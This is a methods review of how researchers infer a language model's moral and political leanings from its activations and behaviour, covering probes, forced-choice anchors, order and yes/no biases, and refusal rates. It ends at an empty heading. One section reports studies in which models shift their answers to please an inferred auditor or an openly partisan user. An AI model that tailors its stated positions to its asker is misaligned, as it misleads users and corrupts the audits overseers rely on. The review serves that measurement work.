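# Reading moral and political leanings from the activations of language models that hedge or refuse

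## Models that withhold a verdict, and how activations are read

Developers train large language models to predict what comes next in huge collections of text, then train them further to act as assistants. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. These assistants often give no verdict on contested moral and political questions. But a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each word, and anyone with full access to the model can record them. Researchers have used these recordings to look for a political or moral lean, meaning a consistent tendency to favour one side, in models whose written answers stay neutral.

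*Withholding* means responding to a contested question without giving a verdict. For abortion, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, chose "Should abortion be legal?" as the survey question that best captures American disagreement, with "legal in all/most cases" on one side and "illegal in all/most cases" on the other. A model can withhold a verdict on this question in at least three ways. It can refuse, saying that it does not discuss the topic. It can give a balanced list, with bodily autonomy and the dangers of unsafe procedures on one side and the moral status of the fetus on the other. Or it can say that, as an AI, it has no opinion.

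Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, treat refusing to answer and listing a balanced set of views as approximations of neutrality. A refusal is hard to misread, but it frustrates users and may keep a minority group from learning its rights. A model that refuses only one side's requests is biased across its answers, even if each refusal looks neutral. A balanced list, which they call reasonable pluralism after the political philosopher John Rawls, tells the user more, but it gets long, and somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable. They also describe avoidance, where the model gives a related fact instead of an answer. For example, a model asked how much to spend on schools might give the current figure, which some readers will take as an endorsement.

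Of these responses, only a claim to have no opinion, such as "I have no view on abortion," describes the model itself, and that description could be false.

### Why developers train for it

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or won't engage with some arguments at all. Anthropic therefore puts instructions into Claude's system prompt, the text that the model receives before a conversation starts. Since early 2024 it has also used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait lists abortion rights, gun control and immigration among the subjects on which Claude should inform without taking sides. In it, Claude says it is generally happy to offer opinions, but adds that on such topics "I don't think it's my place to offer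 an opinion". Someone with very firm views on abortion could say the same. Another trait calls for answers from which nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Both traits concern what Claude's answers reveal, rather than any views it may hold.

OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that ChatGPT only works as a tool for exploring ideas if people trust it to be objective. Developers also face outside pressure. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House made "ideologically neutral" AI a requirement for all government contractors.

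Both companies check the result with automated tests in which another language model grades the answers. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and some bullet points for the other would score badly. The test separately counts refusals and acknowledgements of the opposing view. In November 2025 the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

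Claude's scores have since risen close to 100%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic put Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all at 99% in October 2026.

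OpenAI's test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, which range from charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative. The grader gives a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and checks for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and declining to engage without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o). The remaining bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally charged prompts, and one of its most common forms was the model presenting a political opinion as its own.

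Both tests penalize refusal, so training a model to do well on them should push it away from refusing and towards giving balanced answers. A balanced answer is more awkward than a refusal for someone who wants to know where the model stands, because it contains plenty of political content but no verdict.

### What a high score leaves open

One model might have a settled position on abortion but set it aside whenever it helps a user, while another has no position. If a user asks each for the best essay in favour of a ban and the best essay against one, both models may write two equally good essays and so pass Anthropic's test. Both would also do well on OpenAI's test, provided that the first model keeps its position out of its answers. A score of 99% is therefore good evidence about how Claude treats its users, but almost no evidence about which of the two models it resembles.

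This is no failing in the tests, which measure what their makers care about. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, are explicit that bias and opinion are different things: someone who dislikes all animals equally has a strong stance on cats and no bias against them. Their own test looks for asymmetries that single answers hide. It scores consistency of rhetoric and helpfulness separately, because a model that hedges everything will look balanced in its rhetoric, and only the helpfulness score gives it away. (Graders can miss this. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded neutral but never did what the user had requested.)

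Current models look much less balanced by the standard of Phan and colleagues. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on consistency of rhetoric and 76.3% on helpfulness. It wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with many more qualifications. An answer can therefore favour one side without stating a verdict. This does not by itself show that the model holds a position, because a trained rule against attacks on religious minorities could produce the same pattern in a model with no view of either religion.

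Human readers also notice a tilt. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 contested issues. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, but not Grok, won more approval on average from the liberal side. When answers were written to give each side one short paragraph, the average gap in approval was below 5%. Developers need to know how people react to the text, but these ratings don't show what inside the model produced it.

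The political leaning a model shows also depends on the kind of request. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes some 148,000 texts that six models wrote on Swedish political issues. Five of the six usually ended up near the middle, with GPT mostly neutral and Grok the outlier. But Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a GPT model told to name one candidate in the American midterm races picked the Democrat 97% of the time, and a Grok model picked the Republican 92% of the time. The two studies differ in country, task and probably model version, so they do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to treat neutral prose as proof that a model has no political leaning.

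Ordinary use will not settle the question either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week, reports that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for make up about 0.01% of conversations in the United States. A model could have a pronounced lean and almost never receive a request that would reveal it.

### From text to a probe score

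All the tests so far stop at the model's output. Going further means recording what the model computes on the way there.

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, each of which revises the result of the layer before. For each token, every layer produces a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's *activations*. Even the handful of tokens in "Should abortion be legal?" yields hundreds of vectors, so a researcher has to choose which to use. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, because by then the model has processed the whole question.

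A *linear probe* turns one such vector into a single score. The researcher collects activations for texts that already have labels, say speeches by Republicans and Democrats, and fits one weight to each position in the vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Suppose (absurdly) that a vector had only three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and that fitting had produced the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and a constant of −0.1. The score is then

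(0.8 × 2.0) + (0.3 × −1.0) + (−0.4 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.0.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this score into 0.73, and the researcher would report a 73% probability that the text belongs with the Republican speeches. A probe's *readout* is the score or verdict it produces for a particular prompt.

The weights also define a *direction*, a line through the space of possible activations along which the two groups are separated. A cruder method, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, often works about as well.

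*AUC* measures how well a probe tells the groups apart. It is the chance that a random text from the positive group (here the Republican speeches) scores higher than a random text from the other group, and guessing gives 0.5. If two Republican speeches score 1.0 and 0.2 and two Democratic ones score 0.5 and −0.7, the Republican speech scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. A probe with an excellent AUC can therefore still put the border between left and right in the wrong place.

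Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. One feature might respond to court rulings on abortion, while another might have no meaning that researchers can identify.

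Probes and SAEs show that some information is present in the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers usually check this by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. They then see whether the output changes, for instance whether an essay on abortion law becomes more supportive of restrictions.

The version of the model that the activations come from also matters. The *base model* has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or norms, so it has not been rewarded for withholding a verdict. The *aligned model*, also called the instruct or chat model, has gone through post-training, in which developers reward traits like the ones Anthropic wrote for Claude.

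### Representing a view and favouring it

If the earlier readout of 73% came from the sentence "The law should protect life from conception," it would not by itself show that the model leans conservative. The number is an estimate that the activations resemble those for Republican speeches, and they could do so for quite different reasons.

The model may represent the sentence as conservative without favouring that view. It may represent that some person holds the view, such as the text's author or a user who seems to want agreement. Or the model may favour the view itself, meaning that it tends towards that side when nobody has assigned it one. The readout concerns the model's own lean only in this last case.

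In the texts researchers usually fit probes on, these three properties occur together. A Republican senator's speech against abortion is conservative text, its author holds the view, and a model continuing the speech is disposed to produce more conservative text. Any of the three would separate the Republican speeches from the Democratic ones. The fitting procedure selects whatever separates them best, so a researcher cannot tell from a high AUC which property the probe has picked up.

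Other prompts can help distinguish these explanations. For example, a user might paste in the senator's speech and ask for a rebuttal. The speech is still conservative and the senator still believes it, but the model is about to argue the other side. If the probe's score stays high throughout the rebuttal, the probe is probably tracking the topic or the senator. If the score drops as the rebuttal begins, the probe may be tracking the slant of what the model is writing, though the user asked for that slant.

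If anything, training a model to be even-handed makes its leanings harder to read from its activations. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to pass an Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A model that can do this must represent in some detail which arguments are conservative, which are liberal, and who tends to make them. A probe should therefore find political information even in a fully neutral model, so finding it is not evidence of a lean.

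Steering gives only limited evidence of a model's own political leaning. If adding a direction to the model's activations makes an essay more conservative, then the model does use that direction when it writes. But the direction may represent only knowledge of how conservatives talk, which a novelist of any political leaning could use to write a conservative character.

To show that a model favours a side rather than only represents it, a researcher needs an independent measure of which side the model favours. This measure, called an *anchor*, is used to train or check the readout. An obvious candidate is the side the model picks when a prompt makes it choose, though anchors can also be artefacts.

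If a readout does track what the model favours, how much it means depends partly on whether the lean is stable across prompts. If the lean flips when the researcher rewords the abortion question, when the user wants advice instead of an essay, or when the system prompt gives the model a different persona, it reflects the prompt more than the model.

The other question is whether the lean matches the base model's lean or the skew of the pretraining text. Fisher and colleagues count both training data and later human feedback among the sources of political bias. If post-training only taught the model to withhold a verdict, the aligned model's lean should resemble the base model's, and a surplus of liberal or conservative writing in the pretraining text would be a natural explanation for it. If post-training shifted the lean itself, the base model will be a poor guide to it. If the readout changes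 sign from prompt to prompt, there is no single lean to compare with the base model or the pretraining text.

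## Finding out whether there is a position to read

A probe returns a score for any prompt, including prompts on which the model favours neither side. Before recording any activations, a researcher therefore needs an anchor, which is evidence from the model's behaviour that shows whether it favours a side on each question. Fixing the anchor first also prevents the researcher from trying several and keeping the one that agrees with the probe scores.

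### Ways to get an anchor

The most direct method is forced choice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 contested questions and told them to pick between two opposing one-sentence answers to each. They sampled six picks per question from each model and balanced which answer came first. The picks split evenly in 13 of the 1,320 combinations of model and question, and they treated the model as having no position in those cases.

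Using forced choice to find a model's position assumes that the side it picks when told to choose is the side it would favour anyway. That may be wrong, since a person told to choose between two parties in a country they know nothing about would also name one. Pradhan and colleagues define a model's position as its forced-choice behaviour and make no claim about belief.

Skipping the written answer takes less compute. The researcher lists the options as A and B and measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with each letter. One pass through the model gives a graded result, say 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. This assumes that the model answers in its first token, but chat models often open with "Sure" or with a refusal.

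Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked that assumption on 414 opinion-survey questions. They compared the most probable letter for the first token with the option the model chose in its written answer. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the mismatch. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

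Those models are now very old. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) later compared eight methods on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. It presented the same survey questions with and without option letters, and in original and reversed order, then measured how well the answers agreed across formats (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, first-token probabilities scored 0.27. Forcing the model to output one of the valid options scored 0.74, and letting it write freely and then classifying the text scored 0.76. The task was to predict how particular people would answer, not to find the model's own view, so the numbers apply only roughly here. Still, the 2024 warning continued to apply in late 2025, and token probabilities are better used to supplement other measures than on their own.

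The remaining method is to let the model write freely and have other language models judge which side its answer takes. The judges need a category for answers that take no side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers Swedish political issues, uses five labels for the strength and direction of a stance and treats refusal as a separate sixth outcome.

Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it often disagrees with forced choice. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of answer on ten contentious topics. For seven open-weight models, answers in the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. Disagreement among the three judges added more noise. Depending on the pair, two judges placed an open-weight model's answer in the same category (for, neutral or against) 70% to 78%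 of the time, but a closed model's answer only 40% to 58% of the time.

Judges can do much better than this. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten frontier models 20 moral dilemmas and asked them to say in their own words what they would do. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and they never named opposite sides for the 22,471 answers that both considered committed. All 159 disagreements were about whether the answer committed to a side.

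I suspect that this explains most of the gap between the two studies' judges.

Huang's answers gave a decision 97.5% of the time, whereas answers on political topics often hedge, so judges of political text face difficult borderline cases far more often. Free text is therefore a good anchor when models commit to a position but a poor one when they hedge or refuse, which are the cases that matter most here.

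Some researchers use role-play to try to get past the hedging. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), initially noncommittal models settled on positions over several turns of a scripted scenario. But Qwen sometimes invented personal details and new participants, and Grok and GPT sometimes took on religious personalities, so a position that emerges this way may belong to the character rather than the model.

### Why a model might give no verdict

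A model that says nothing about abortion may be withholding a position, may have no firm position, or may be unable to do what the prompt asks, for instance because it represents too little about the subject to reason from a given side. A probe can recover a position only in the first case.

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, examines models' inability to express a position. He compared two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 126 political statements. He had them answer as themselves, as a liberal and as a conservative, with and without arguments for either side. Although the requests were harmless, Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, especially on socially contentious topics, while Gemma usually complied. When he steered both models in a conservative direction, Gemma's answers became more conservative, but the main effect on Llama was more refusals.

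Kabir then used sparse autoencoders to count the features that each statement activated. The average was 7.3 times as high in Gemma. When he switched off 71 of Gemma's most important political features, its refusals rose sharply on most topics. He concludes that refusals can come from a lack of political representations rather than from a safety rule.

The switching-off experiment shows that damage to a model's features can produce refusals, but it is less clear that Llama refuses for this reason. The count of 7.3 covers every feature that the statements activated, political or not, and the number of active features depends partly on how each autoencoder was built. Counting only the features that were stronger on one side of Kabir's paired training examples gives 334 for Gemma and 167 for Llama. Llama's refusals were also concentrated on one side's views, a pattern that a trained aversion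 to conservative content would also produce. With only two models, the study can't separate these explanations.

Asking the model to argue each side is a simple check for inability, and current assistants pass it. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests to argue a political side, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, and Grok 4.3 10%. The same assistants respond very differently when asked for a verdict.

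Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants. In most of them, a scripted user first revealed their views on a topic. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal whenever the model gave no view of its own, even if it gave a balanced list. As a control, he had users ask about pineapple on pizza.

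| Assistant | Abortion, user reveals no views | Abortion, all conversations | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 76% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 78% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 85% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 27% |

The percentages are refusal rates. Timoneda reads the pizza results as evidence that the models hold back on politics because of a policy, not because they are unable to take a side. This is convincing for Claude and Grok, but Mistral refused more than half the time even on pizza. Questions about pizza also require no political knowledge, so the better evidence is that these assistants will argue a political side on request. Grok 4.3 refused 10% of the time when Phan and colleagues asked it to argue a side, and 85% of the time when Timoneda's users asked for its opinion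 on abortion.

After researchers rule out inability, they still have the harder job of telling whether a model is withholding a position or has no firm one. Forcing the model to choose helps a little. Pradhan and colleagues found that two models, Muse Glimmer and Claude Sonnet 5, gave no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. When forced to choose, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4%. But a model can also pick a side very consistently without having a firm position.

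### Picks without conviction

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked models and people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In one version, respondents could also choose to flip a coin. People used this option across most scenarios. The models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it the most of any model, did so much less than people.

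The researchers tried four other ways of expressing indecision, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", and the models still rarely chose them. Training four open models on human decisions made them pick the coin flip more often, but more than 60% of those picks came in cases where the person had not been undecided. So offering a model a "can't decide" option is a weak test of whether it has a position. (The models were older ones, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may behave differently.)

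Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem either. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78% of calls. On opinion-survey questions with an assigned persona, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

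Six identical picks could therefore reflect a strong preference or a tiny one that the model magnifies every time. For the same reason, the rarity of even splits in the forced-choice experiment (13 out of 1,320) is not good evidence that the models have positions on nearly everything. Six picks would split evenly 31% of the time if a model without a position picked like a fair coin, but models don't pick that way. Jang and colleagues got more variation by changing the order of the options and the phrasing of the question between calls, which is a better use of repeated samples than repeating an identical question.

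### Bias towards "yes" and towards a place on the page

Moral questions often take a yes/no form: does the model approve of lying to protect a friend? A "yes" might express approval, but it might also reflect a liking for the word "yes" or for whichever option comes first. Huang separates these by asking about the same act in two ways. In "Do you approve?", answering "yes" endorses the act. In "Do you oppose?", answering "no" endorses it. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the act when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it takes a "no". Then

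stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that answers "yes" to everything has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so its stance is 0 and its bias is 1. A model that endorses the act under either wording has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0.

If "yes" always comes first, the bias still combines the effect of the word with the effect of its position. Huang therefore also ran every question with "no" first. Changing the order reverses the position effect but not the word effect, so the average of the two biases gives the word effect and half their difference gives the position effect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias with "yes" first was −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. The model strongly preferred "no" and mildly preferred the option listed last.

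Swapping "yes" and "no" misses a model's preference for the answer that affirms the question. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. But when Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order, the model still preferred the affirming answer, with a strength of 0.42 out of a possible 1. It tended to affirm both that it approved of something and that it opposed it.

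The models may still have had moral stances. Huang also had them rate how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale and the wording. The free-text decisions matched the stances from these ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87, and matched those from the balanced yes/no answers equally well. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and they disappeared where it clearly favoured one course. So if a model's pick changes with the order of the options, it probably has no firm position on that item. The evidence comes from 20 well-known dilemmas, which the models may have met in training, so it is better evidence about the effects of question form than about unfamiliar moral problems.

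### Who seems to be asking

Models recognize that a policy question with lettered answers looks like a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models to describe the person behind such a prompt, and in 94% of replies the models named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan questions, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

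The models' answers also depended on who was asking. With no information about the asker, they answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 partisan survey items. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. The equivalent sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

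Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models adjust their answers to suit the auditor they infer. They have strong evidence that models accommodate an openly partisan user, though some of the effect may come from models treating the user's stated politics as an instruction to answer like a Republican. The evidence about the inferred auditor is weaker. Answers moved right by only about 0.03 when the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", compared with 0.47 when the asker was a conservative Republican. If the usual left lean were mostly politeness towards a researcher, it should have shrunk by more than 0.03. An anchor from a plain survey prompt therefore probably reflects more than the survey format, but it does describe the model's behaviour towards someone with no stated politics.

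Adding a backstory to get a model to take a position can also change which position it takes. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek's positions averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and as high as 8.21 for others, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Those answers are no use as an anchor, because the user's views largely determine them.

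Scoring refusals as 5, the midpoint, would hide all this. Grok would look moderate on abortion, although the positions it took were mostly restrictive. Timoneda instead analyses refusals as a separate outcome, arguing that declining to judge is different from holding a moderate view.

Loaded words can also change which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions. In multiple-choice format, this reversed the side open-weight models took in 24.0% of pairs. Closed models reversed in 7.3% of pairs, but their rates varied widely. GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9%. The terms carry different assumptions, so a reversal is not always a mistake, but it does mean that one wording is not enough to establish a model's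 position.

### A short procedure

The following routine guards against most of these problems.

1. Write several versions of each question. Make some look like a survey and others like a message from an ordinary user, and give each side's preferred terms equal use. List each side first half the time.
2. Ask every version more than once, each time in a new conversation. Spread the samples over many versions instead of repeating one.
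3. Choose the threshold for "no position" before collecting any answers.
4. Leave items below the threshold out of the data that trains the probe. Count refusals separately, and check whether one side or one wording loses more items than the other.

The last check matters because missing answers are not always random. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable ratings from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on only 59% of the prompts that described a user, and more ratings were missing when the user was conservative.

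Take an invented item: should a city charge drivers to enter its centre? The researcher writes six versions and asks each one twice with the charge listed first and twice with it listed second, which makes 24 picks. An item counts as a position if at least 70% of the picks favour one side and neither order produces a majority for the other side. These are the invented results:

| Version | Picks for the charge when listed first (of 2) | Picks for the charge when listed second (of 2) |
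|---|---|---|
| Survey question 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Survey question 2 | 2 | 1 |
| User message 1 | 2 | 1 |
| User message 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Calls it a "congestion charge" | 2 | 2 |
| Calls it a "driving tax" | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The model picks the charge 18 times out of 24 (75%), 11 of 12 times when it is listed first and 7 of 12 when it is listed second. The item passes because the model picks the charge more often than not in both orders. Huang's formulas also apply to order, giving a stance of 11/12 + 7/12 − 1 = 0.50 and a bias towards the first option of 11/12 − 7/12 = 0.33. The model leans towards the charge, but a good part of its apparent preference comes from the order. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, though that figure overstates the evidence because repeated picks from one model are not independent.

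Suppose the model had picked the charge only 3 times out of 12 when it came second. The total would be 14 out of 24, or 58%, and the stance would fall to 0.17. The researcher would record "no position" and exclude the item. Someone who had always listed the charge first would have seen 11 picks out of 12 and trained the probe on a position the model does not reliably hold.

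## Probes trained on uncontroversial comparisons

If a model refuses to pick a side even when told to, forced choice provides no answer to check a probe against. One alternative is to train a probe on harmless questions, which the model will answer, and then apply it to contested ones. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made an early direct attempt at this. Its models are from 2023 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to current assistants, but the method and the objections to it are still relevant.

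### From "happy or sad" to left or right

Tang and colleagues told a model not to be prejudiced and then asked a question like "Which is more positive: happy or sad?" They recorded the model's activation at each of the two items, using the last token when an item had several. Call the activation at "happy" h_a and the one at "sad" h_b. With its weights written as θ, the probe estimates the probability that the model prefers a to b:

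logit P(a preferred to b) = θ·(h_a − h_b)

The dot means a weighted sum, and logit P is ln(P/(1 − P)), the inverse of the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a score for each item. Fitting the probe means finding the θ that makes the preferences in the training pairs most probable.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the weighted sum θ·h is 1.2 for "happy" and 0.4 for "sad". The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69, so the probe gives a 69% probability that the model prefers "happy". The researcher then puts "socialism" and "conservatism" into the same prompt and leaves θ unchanged. If their weighted sums are 0.9 and 0.6, the probe gives "socialism" a probability of 0.57, even if the model's written answer is a refusal. Nobody has told the probe which political term should win. (Other researchers have transferred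 truth and morality probes to controversial statements in a similar way.)

Kirin (2026) points out in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* that scoring the difference between two items is the same as scoring each one separately and subtracting. Only the difference counts, so the probe can rank socialism above conservatism without showing whether the model represents either as good. These models also process text from left to right, so they compute the activation at the first item before they reach the second, and that activation can't contain the result of the comparison.

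Giving each item a single score also assumes that one ordering explains all of a model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this assumption on open-weight models that had to choose between every pair of items in four sets, including jokes and people in moral dilemmas. Several orderings predicted the choices better than one did. The same could easily be true of political terms, since a model might rank ideologies differently on economics and on religion. A high score also means only that the model tends to pick that item in answer to the question asked. In the moral dilemmas, the question was whom to sacrifice, so the model protected the highest-scoring people least.

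### Training sets and accuracy

Tang and colleagues built three harmless training sets:

- 50 moral actions, such as sharing, and 50 immoral ones, such as stealing
- 150 positive emotions and 150 negative ones
- 500 pairs of whole numbers between −1000 and 1000, where the larger number counts as more positive

They randomly swapped the order of the two items so that the probe could not rely on position. They also avoided general lists of nice and nasty words, because a training word like "reform" could raise the score of "reformationist" when they later tested religious terms.

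The experiments used thirteen models from six families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For the Llama 2, Code Llama and Mistral models, the training labels were the model's own answers. The other six models did not answer coherently enough, so their labels came from the human-made lists. For those six, the probe learned to find the words that people consider positive, without using the model's own choices.

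The standard method at the time was the *word embedding association test* (WEAT), which checks whether a word's vector is closer on average to a set of positive words or to a set of negative ones. It works poorly for numbers, because six is larger than one but smaller than seven and so belongs in neither set. The new probe was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than WEAT when averaged over layers, models and training sets, which means 27% fewer errors. On numbers, it was 7.9 points more accurate. On emotions, WEAT left little room for improvement. For Mistral, it averaged 93.8% and the probe averaged 94.1%.

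For politics, the more relevant test is whether a probe trained on one set works on another. Tang and colleagues tried all six combinations, such as training on numbers and testing on emotions, and report 93% accuracy, against 91% for WEAT. So the probe had learned more than a list of emotion words. It may have learned something like which item is more positive, which would be a good reason to expect it to work on other kinds of item.

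But people agree on the answers in all three sets. Nearly everyone regards sharing as more positive than stealing, so high accuracy shows that the probe recovers common valuations, not that it recovers a particular model's view where people disagree. For the political pairs, Tang and colleagues had no check like the one forced choice provides. They reply that their results match earlier studies of what models write, some of which found a preference for Western nationalities and for libertarian values. That is some support, but agreement with findings about models in general is weaker evidence than a check on the same model with the same items.

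### The political results

For politics, Tang and colleagues used 70 left- and right-wing ideologies and 98 authoritarian and libertarian ones. GPT-4 supplied the names and the researchers checked them by hand. A group's *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the probe gives that group's item a probability above 0.5. The figures below are averages over three probes, one for each harmless training set, all using activations from the model's middle layer.

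| Model | Left beats right | Libertarian beats authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| Code Llama 13B | 58.3% | 55.8% |
| Code Llama 34B | 57.3% | 56.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.1% | 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| MPT-Instruct 7B | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| MPT-Instruct 30B | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| WizardVicuna 13B | 61.1% | 62.5% |
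| WizardVicuna 13B, uncensored | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 71.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-J 6B, further trained on 4chan | 44.7% | 68.1% |

The left came out ahead in twelve of the thirteen models, although the margin for the smallest Code Llama was not statistically significant. Win rates were further from 50% in politics than in the other areas tested: 13 points on average, compared with 7.7 for religion, 6.8 for nationality and 5.6 for men and women in various careers. In Mistral, European countries beat African ones in 65.6% of pairs. (The paper's text says that almost all the models prefer African countries, but its table has Europe ahead in ten of the thirteen.)

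The left-wing lean also appeared in a model without safety training. The uncensored version of WizardVicuna, which was not trained to refuse, had a left-wing win rate of 65.3%, compared with 61.1% for the ordinary version. A gap of about four points between two models is too small to show that safety training reduced the lean.

GPT-J provides the best evidence that the probe measures something real about a model. After further training on posts from the far-right politics board of the forum 4chan, its left-wing win rate fell from 71.3% to 44.7%, making it the only model with the right ahead. If the scores depended only on the researchers' wording, this training should have made little difference. However, GPT-J had no instruction training, so it is not an assistant that withholds verdicts, and its probe used the human-made labels. The change shows that the readout responds to the slant of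 the training text, but not that it can recover a position an aligned model holds back.

*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern in model outputs by measuring the sentiment that models assign to named politicians. Politicians from left-libertarian parties received more positive sentiment and those from right-authoritarian parties more negative, and this bias was stronger in larger models. Politicians from centrist parties also received relatively positive sentiment, which a win rate between left and right would not show.

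### How much a win rate shows

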